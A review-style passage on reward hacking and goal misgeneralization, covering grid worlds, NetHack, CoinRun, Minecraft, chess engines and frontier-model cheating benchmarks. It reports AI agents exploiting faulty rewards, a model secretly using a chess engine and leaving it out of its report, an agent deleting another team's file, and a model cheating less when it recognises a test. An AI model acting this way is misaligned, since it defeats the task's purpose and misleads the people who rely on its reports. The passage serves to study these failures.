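*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study from May 2026, examined model-written rewards more systematically. In its main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine small grid worlds, with ten training runs per condition. In one condition, the agent trained on Haiku's first draft. In another, the agent first trained for 500 episodes, and Haiku used the results and a list of common faults to revise the reward program, up to three times. The table gives success rates for four of the grid worlds.

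| Task | No added reward | Hand-written reward | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Find a key and search a corridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Revision helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps. On the lava and four-room tasks, the agent did better without any added reward.

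The study found two common faults. In one, Haiku misunderstood the programming interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action. In the other, called "reward flooding", small bonuses at every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One program for the door task gave +0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, earning a high total but finishing the task in only about 5% of episodes. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

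Such a bonus favours delay because even an agent standing next to the goal earns more by continuing to walk than by reaching it. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that walks forward forever collects 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If it has to turn on every fourth step, it still collects about 1.5. Reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the episode, which also ends the bonuses.

On the door task, success depended mostly on which program Haiku wrote. When the researchers trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%). Writing three programs and keeping the one that did best in a short trial gave 92.3% success without revision.

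The benefit of revision is less certain than the table suggests, because the first-draft condition received less guidance. In a fairer comparison, three models had the list of faults and a full description of the interface from the start, and revision made no statistically significant difference for any of them on either of the two tasks tested. With this guidance, Claude Opus 5's first drafts reached 91% on the door task and 84% on the corridor task. Much of the improvement may therefore come from warning the model about known faults before it writes.

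### Learning from preferences between events

NetHack displays short text messages such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages to build a reward. They collected messages from games played by agents of varying skill and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model, which picked the one that suggested better progress or declined to choose. They then trained a small network to give each message a number r, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b was

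P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

This network supplies the reward during training, so Llama 2 does not have to judge every step. Klissarov and colleagues set the lower-scoring half of the rewards to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. A second identical message earns an eighth of the first reward, and endless repetition would earn a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use objects that their controls didn't let them use.

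Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed their pets less often, which a person might want but nobody had specified. Players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the rate for Motif's agents varied widely between runs.

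The reward also depends on the instructions given to the model. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the trained agents killed 150% more monsters than agents trained with a neutral prompt. But the new reward also gave higher scores to messages about attacking the pet, which had been among the lowest-scoring under the original instructions.

### The hallucinated Oracle

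In one standard NetHack task, the agent receives 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon, and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues added Motif's reward to the task's own, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues later put the figure at 40%.

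The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It waited, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random other creatures. The agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the game displayed the monster as the Oracle. The success test checked only whether an Oracle appeared to be next to the agent, so it awarded the 50 points.

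The task's own success test was at fault, because a hallucinated Oracle would have earned the same 50 points without Motif's reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick, but they made no real progress towards the true Oracle either. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, which the trick requires. The messages it rewarded most also included reports of kills and offers to eat a corpse, which may have led the agent towards the mold.

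Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards together produce bad behaviour that neither produces alone. The term describes how the agent found the exploit, but it understates the problem with the task reward, which seemed harmless only because no agent had been able to exploit it. Potential-based shaping would not have fixed that problem.

Two further experiments help separate the roles of the rewards. In one, Klissarov and colleagues removed the exploit by changing the success test so that it no longer counted an Oracle the agent saw while hallucinating. With the same kind of learned reward, the agent still solved the task, though less often. In the other, they kept the faulty test and reworded Llama 2's instructions without substantially changing their meaning. The agent then went down into the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The exploit was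 still available, but the new wording happened to lead the agent away from it.

### Revision depends on the success test

Automation makes it practical to reward many more tasks, and to revise a bad reward without a person rewriting the code. It doesn't guarantee that the reward fits the task, because the revision methods treat the success test as correct. Li and colleagues' system analyses only failed episodes, so it would have counted every hallucinated Oracle as a success and skipped it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses an automatic warning when rewards are high but success is below 20%, and the Oracle agent's recorded success rate was above that. Neither check would have prompted a change to the reward, though detectors designed for exploits of AI judges may do better.

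## Can an agent be rewarded correctly and still pursue the wrong goal?

In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained on a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments on this in RL agents, using modified versions of small video games. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored well on a poor reward, these agents scored badly on a correct reward once the game changed.

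### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, each with the coin at the end. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

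An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so without a comparison its success rate could make it look as if it had partly learned to get the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards.

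Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a different baseline and found that agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. The coin may therefore have had a little influence on the agents' behavior.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even when coins appeared only in the last fifth of it during training. Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner. Agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large region.

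The agent that ran to the end could have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall next to the coin. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through, which fits moving right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

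### When an intermediate item becomes the goal

Another of their games, Keys and Chests, is closer to a Minecraft item chain. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses one key per chest to open them. Only chests earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward.

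The agent had learned to pursue keys even though they earned no reward. If the designer had also added a subtask reward for keys, collecting spare ones might have been the best policy, and the reward would have been at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal and a badly generalized one can occur together.

As in the earlier example of iron and caves, even a well-chosen subtask reward can't distinguish an agent that looks for an item from one that looks for whatever usually comes with it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how little training may do to correct this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a share α of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other levels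 and at most 1 in each of these, so

average loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

If iron lies outside caves in one world out of 200, an agent that always heads for caves loses at most 0.5% of the best possible return. Training seldom gets that close to the optimum, so it may stop before this loss affects what the agent learns.

Minecraft partly limits this confusion because ore enters the inventory only if the agent aims at it and mines it, whereas running right in CoinRun picks up the coin automatically. An agent that regularly earns the reward must therefore respond to the ore itself at close range. A substitute goal is more likely to affect where the agent searches.

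When several policies earn the same reward, the starting point can decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model that mixes fixed policies, with RL changing only their shares. Each policy has a score η that determines its share w. Training changes the score at the rate

dη/dt = w · (r − R)

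where r is that policy's average reward and R is the average for the whole mixture. Of two equally good policies, the one with the larger share therefore gains faster until the worse policies have gone. An agent that starts from imitation, like VPT, might keep a common human habit over a rarer one for this reason, even though the reward favours neither.

When agents are trained in phases, goals from earlier phases can persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Of these, 96 went through two stages of three million steps each. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object predicted which one the agent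 would choose more often.

After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and learned less about the new features. In an iron-sword curriculum, the phases for logs, planks and crafting tables might similarly strengthen an attraction to anything brown. That attraction would not need the mesa-optimizer that the curriculum's designers suspected, since Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without one.

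### The villager under the leaves

In the best-known Minecraft case, *Interpretability in Action* looked for something that VPT's diamond-pickaxe agent might confuse with a tree, because vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features. The first candidates were villagers in brown clothing who happened to be standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked them, but it lost interest when they ran away.

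The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes. They put leaves and logs above him and four invisible barrier blocks around him to keep him still. The agent approached this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes, it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

They also placed the agent between two such villagers. In about 100 attempts, it went to each villager about half the time, except for a few attempts in which it ran past both towards real trees and one in which it turned round and walked away. Chance collisions or a fixed habit of turning one way are therefore unlikely explanations.

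Other evidence came from inside the network. Maps of which pixels most affected the agent's output suggested that, from a distance, it relied more on a tree's foliage than on its trunk, which would explain why leaves helped attract it. In one of the image-processing layers, the combined activity showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. The researchers also switched off 8,192 attention outputs one at a time in a recorded episode. This had a meaningful effect only when the agent was already unsure whether to attack, so it reveals little about why the agent chose the villager.

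In a simpler and more informative test, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%. The agent's attack probability is often above 99.99% in front of a real tree. With the restriction in place, it left the villager alone and chopped a tree instead, so it seems to have been less certain about attacking the villager than about attacking a trunk. The restriction also stopped the agent from completing its task, because it got stuck trying to dig through grass after making a wooden pickaxe.

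These findings concern one trained network, and the researchers acknowledge that training with a different random seed might have produced an agent that behaves differently. They did find a similar mistake in STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees in a village, it spent several minutes destroying a house.

### A wrong goal or a failure to see?

*Interpretability in Action* classifies the killing as goal misgeneralization, but its description of the agent mistaking a villager for a tree trunk suggests a perceptual error. On that reading, the agent had the right goal, getting logs, but applied it to the wrong object. The agent's behavior after an attack on the villager supports this, since it opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, and found it empty.

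The agent may have learned the wrong goal, to punch upright brown things under leaves rather than to look for trees. Punching such things yielded logs in training, and the reward did little to distinguish the two goals. But the reward also had no penalty for killing villagers, so this is not a clear example of a correct reward.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could freeze the layers that process images and train the rest of the network with a penalty for hitting villagers, using only villagers standing in the open. Once the agent reliably left those villagers alone, researchers would test it on one under leaves. If it spared him too, its visual layers could already tell him from a trunk, and the original problem lay in what the agent had learned to attack. If it attacked him but still spared the others, perception would be the more likely cause. An easier first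 step would be to train a small classifier to tell villagers from trunks using the agent's internal activity, but the classifier might pick up information the agent never uses.

In CoinRun, the agent may not detect the coin at all, although the case looks clearer because the agent doesn't mistake anything else for it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper networks to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. A helper given the screen image triggered a handover 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's internal representation did so less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. If so, the wrong goal and the poor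 perception have the same cause, because an agent that can succeed by running right doesn't need to detect coins.

An agent's apparent preferences can also come from details of the image. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned to value colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image shown to the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. When they corrected this in a simpler maze, most agents still preferred the gem.

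When the line was green instead of red, however, many agents preferred the line. Screens produce yellow by combining red and green, and each agent had apparently learned to detect its target mainly through one of these channels. Which channel it used depended on the random seed. Someone who tested only a red line would have said the agents' goal concerned yellow objects, when many of them were responding to green light.

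A third possibility is that the agent lacks skill. Slides by Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because changed contrast has corrupted its view, which they count as a failure of capability. For cases that are harder to classify, their paper compares how well the agent's path is explained by heading for a particular square and by reacting to nearby cells according to a fixed rule. On constructed grid paths, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that wandered after starting somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. The definition also requires the agent to receive low reward in the new situation, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it does not specify how low.

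Making the game easier is a more practical check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes more than 224 variations on Atari games, most of them simplifications that should not lower a human player's score. If an agent does worse on an easier version, the cause can't be greater difficulty, but it could be that the game looks unfamiliar.

### Remedies and their results

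Given the 2% result in CoinRun, a designer might add levels that separate the intended goal from its substitutes, but may not know what the substitutes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find such levels automatically, using the agent's regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that heads for the corner of a maze has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that selects high-regret levels should show the agent more of those mazes. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

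The experiments used three mazes and varied the share of levels that separated the goals. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals before they learned the right one in two of the mazes, including a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the third. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough in a maze that had needed 10%. The strongest version edited existing levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

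A designer can calculate the best possible return exactly in a small maze, but in Minecraft would have to estimate it from the agent's own highest score. In Keys and Chests, estimating it this way made the level-editing method worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well in levels with few chests, so its highest score there was low and its regret looked small. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels, and it can't select levels that its generator never produces.

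Armstrong and colleagues instead showed their agent 50 levels with the coin moved, then had it form two hypotheses about what was rewarded, reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. After a person picked the correct hypothesis from a pair of images, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without a person's choice, got the coin in 65.42%. The result is hard to build on because the algorithm is proprietary and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain in detail how it forms the hypotheses.

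Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. This raised its success rate, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the requests came earlier.

If people can read an agent's policy, they may find the problem before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of explicit if-then tests. The agent had learned to cross a grid with lava, but the researchers could see from its tree that it had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. They call this goal misgeneralization, although getting stuck looks more like a failure of skill than pursuit of the wrong goal. A later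 policy, also readable, solved the varied grids.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when agents plan by proposing their own targets, a component that rejects unreachable targets reduces both the pursuit of wrong goals and failures of skill. This would help when a target exists only in the agent's predictions, but it would not have stopped the CoinRun agent from pursuing the wrong goal, because that agent could reach the end of the level.

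## Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Exploits can become more common as agents improve, because a faulty reward does no harm until an agent can exploit it. In NetHack, the test that accepted a hallucinated Oracle looked sound until Motif's agent survived long enough to exploit it. Exploits can also become less common. In Minecraft, only the weaker of two VPT agents got stuck on phantom crafting tables, probably because the stronger one had better ways to earn reward. Experiments with other agents have found both patterns.

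### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a reward that an agent could hack. Let J₁(π) be the return that policy π can expect under one reward, and J₂(π) its return under another. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

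Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Ties don't count, so a proxy may give equal returns to some policies that the designer ranks differently and still be unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that earns more proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

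Whether a pair is hackable also depends on which policies are available. Suppose a designer wants an iron sword and gives 1 point each for planks, an ingot and the sword. The table compares four policies, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Milestone return | Swords per game |
|---|---|---|
| A: always makes the sword | 3 | 1 |
| B: always gets an ingot, never a sword | 2 | 0 |
| C: always gets planks and nothing more | 1 | 0 |
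| X: makes the sword in a quarter of games, otherwise gets only planks | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If only A, B and C are available, no switch between them raises one return and lowers the other, so the milestone reward is not hackable. Adding X makes it hackable, even though X only mixes A and C, using A in one game out of four. Switching from X to B raises the milestone return from 1.5 to 2 but reduces the number of swords to zero.

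Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable when an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses its actions with some probability. On that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

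Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy does so. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward increases in a fixed direction across that space. If two rewards increase in different directions, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. The stochastic policies fill a region of the space, so a policy inside that region can always move slightly in that direction. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those sets also fill a region.

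Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, some useful proxy reward is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Potential-based shaping passes even the strict test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Milestone rewards generally fail it. However, Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that an agent would never find. For example, a reward for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it.

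The sword example also shows how greater ability can either increase or reduce exploitation. An agent that can't smelt iron is limited to C, so it has nothing to exploit. An agent that can smelt but rarely finishes a sword has to choose between B and X, and the milestone reward favours B. An agent that makes swords reliably can use A, which is best under both rewards. The problem therefore appears at intermediate ability and goes away at high ability. In CoastRunners it would persist, because circling earned more than racing.

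### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of how an agent's ability affects reward hacking. They trained agents of varying ability on nine deliberately faulty rewards, then scored them with a separate "true" reward. The four environments were simulations of highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, plus the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

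"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts faulty proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy gives the right considerations the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological fault measures the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope fault measures the right thing over too small an area. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew.

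| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
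| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of score | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

One of the four misweighted proxies led to a fall, compared with three of the four ontological ones. This is a small sample, but it suggests that slightly wrong weights are less dangerous than measuring the wrong thing.

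In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and merging one more would slow all 20 to 27. If the last car stays on the ramp, the average speed is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the car's passengers never arrive.

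Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen sensible merging and had little warning of what a larger network would do. For this reason, they also proposed a benchmark for detecting policies that exploit the proxy reward. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, even where hacking occurred, so a good correlation early in training is only weak evidence that an agent won't exploit the proxy later.

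The main measure of ability was network size, which varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Three other measures were each tested in one environment. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Testing more of the simulated population for COVID gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same misweighted proxy.

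The other Riverraid reward is an exception. It favoured surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. The fault in the reward did little harm because the skill it encouraged was also useful in the real game. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

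The count of five failures in nine also depends on which true reward Pan and colleagues chose. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment cost more overall. A patient who can't afford insulin might call that a failure, but a doctor might prefer the treatment because it is safer.

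### Language models in the boat race

Newer agents often start from a language model that can already read a map and plan a route. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested such agents on AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017. Some of these have both an observed reward, which the agent can earn, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted.

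One game is a miniature version of CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to drive laps around a small track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao first ran four existing models without further training, then trained smaller models on the observed reward. The table gives average results for three of the existing models and one trained model.

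| Agent | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same model, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after RL | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, drove proper laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. Among the untrained models, the one with the highest observed reward also had the highest hidden reward.

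GPT-5-mini's loop is a doubtful case of reward hacking. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the reward, so the model may have looped only because it lacked this information. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward by 31 points, which suggests that the missing goal explained much of its poor performance. Even with that instruction, it did worse than the Thinking model did without it.

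The trained models are a clearer case. Before RL, the Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both rewards, with no such gap between them. After training on the observed reward, models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the loop. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. But their figures suggest that exploration might not have helped much. Proper laps earned the Thinking model about 24 points of observed reward and the loop earned the trained models about 22, so the observed reward barely favored laps.

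Model size mattered more in a task that penalizes a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The smallest trained models scored near zero on the hidden reward, which is the designer's measure of performance. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached a hidden reward of about 10 and an observed reward of 25, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 40. The larger model still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, but it also earned more hidden reward. Its training stopped before it had fully settled, so the final gap could differ.

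In another task, each step subtracted a point and drowning ended the episode. The smaller models and the 7-billion-parameter model learned to walk into water, but one run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead. More ability helped because an agent that could find the goal scored higher by reaching it than by drowning. The tick penalty in the iron-sword curriculum created the same incentive to die, but the agents there did not act on it.

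An agent can also behave well because it misunderstands its environment. In a task that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward by walking straight onto the tile that could shut it down. Its reasoning shows it mistook the tile for an item to collect. A model that understood what the tile did might have gone around it.

### The chess engine

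Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often tampered with the game without being prompted to, whereas the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. According to Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026), a later version of the paper reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36%.

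These figures fit the idea that stronger models cheat more, but Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found that the wording of the task can matter just as much. He repeated a chess test in which the instructions told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra could access a copy of the Stockfish chess engine and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It did not mention the engine in its final report.

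Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which described an assessment of what the model can work out by its own thinking and did not mention engines. Astra read the definition in all five games, never used the engine, and lost every game. In further tests of ten games each, the phrase "your own reasoning" was enough to cut engine use to one game, while a definition that read only "Your own knowledge" left it at three.

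Hoang argues that the original task was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could reasonably have treated a tool in its environment as part of its ability. On this reading, Astra failed to infer an unstated rule rather than breaking one it understood. The change from 20 of 20 games to none of five is far too large to be chance, and it is hard to explain if Astra would use any means to win.

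Ambiguity doesn't fully excuse the behaviour. Chess has well-known rules, and most people would assume that a test of someone's chess ability forbids asking an engine for moves. A reader of Hoang's post also objected that users can't try every wording to find the one that works, and need to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

A smaller test suggests that Astra may be able to infer the unstated rule. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026) describes ten games in which the prompt included a general agreement about honesty and integrity but didn't mention engines. Astra used the engine in none of them, compared with three of ten games without the agreement. A difference that large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence. The baseline of three in ten, from a different setup with less reasoning, also shows how much the same model's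 rate can vary.

### Lower cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which each model cheated.

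In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models, so a highly capable model doesn't necessarily cheat often.

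The low rates are harder to interpret than the ranking. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot train on them, but outsiders also cannot check how tempting the shortcuts were.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task with a planted shortcut, but in only 7% when an added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's good results could therefore reflect caution under observation, though this quick test of Claude models can't explain the low rates of OpenAI's models.

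Gray Swan found no difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader in a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. In July 2026, all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan's results are good evidence that models take fewer obvious shortcuts in tasks like its own, but not that they have stopped cheating in general.

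### Ability and disposition

To exploit a reward, an agent must be able to find an exploit and be disposed to use it. Astra could evidently use the engine in every chess game, and whether it did depended on a few words of instruction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably had some ability to tamper with the game too, since they tried to when told that normal play would fail. They therefore differed from o3 partly in disposition, though o3 was also the stronger model.

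Researchers can't tell from a cheating rate alone whether a model rarely finds exploits or finds them and chooses not to use them. Suppose two models each cheat in 4% of runs. When researchers ask them to look for exploits, one finds them in 90% of runs and the other in 5%. The first model usually refrains from cheating, while the second uses nearly every exploit it can find and would probably cheat more if it became more capable.

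Comparisons between models suggest that the tendency to exploit rewards depends heavily on training. Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after being trained to cheat on some programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models began cheating on other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

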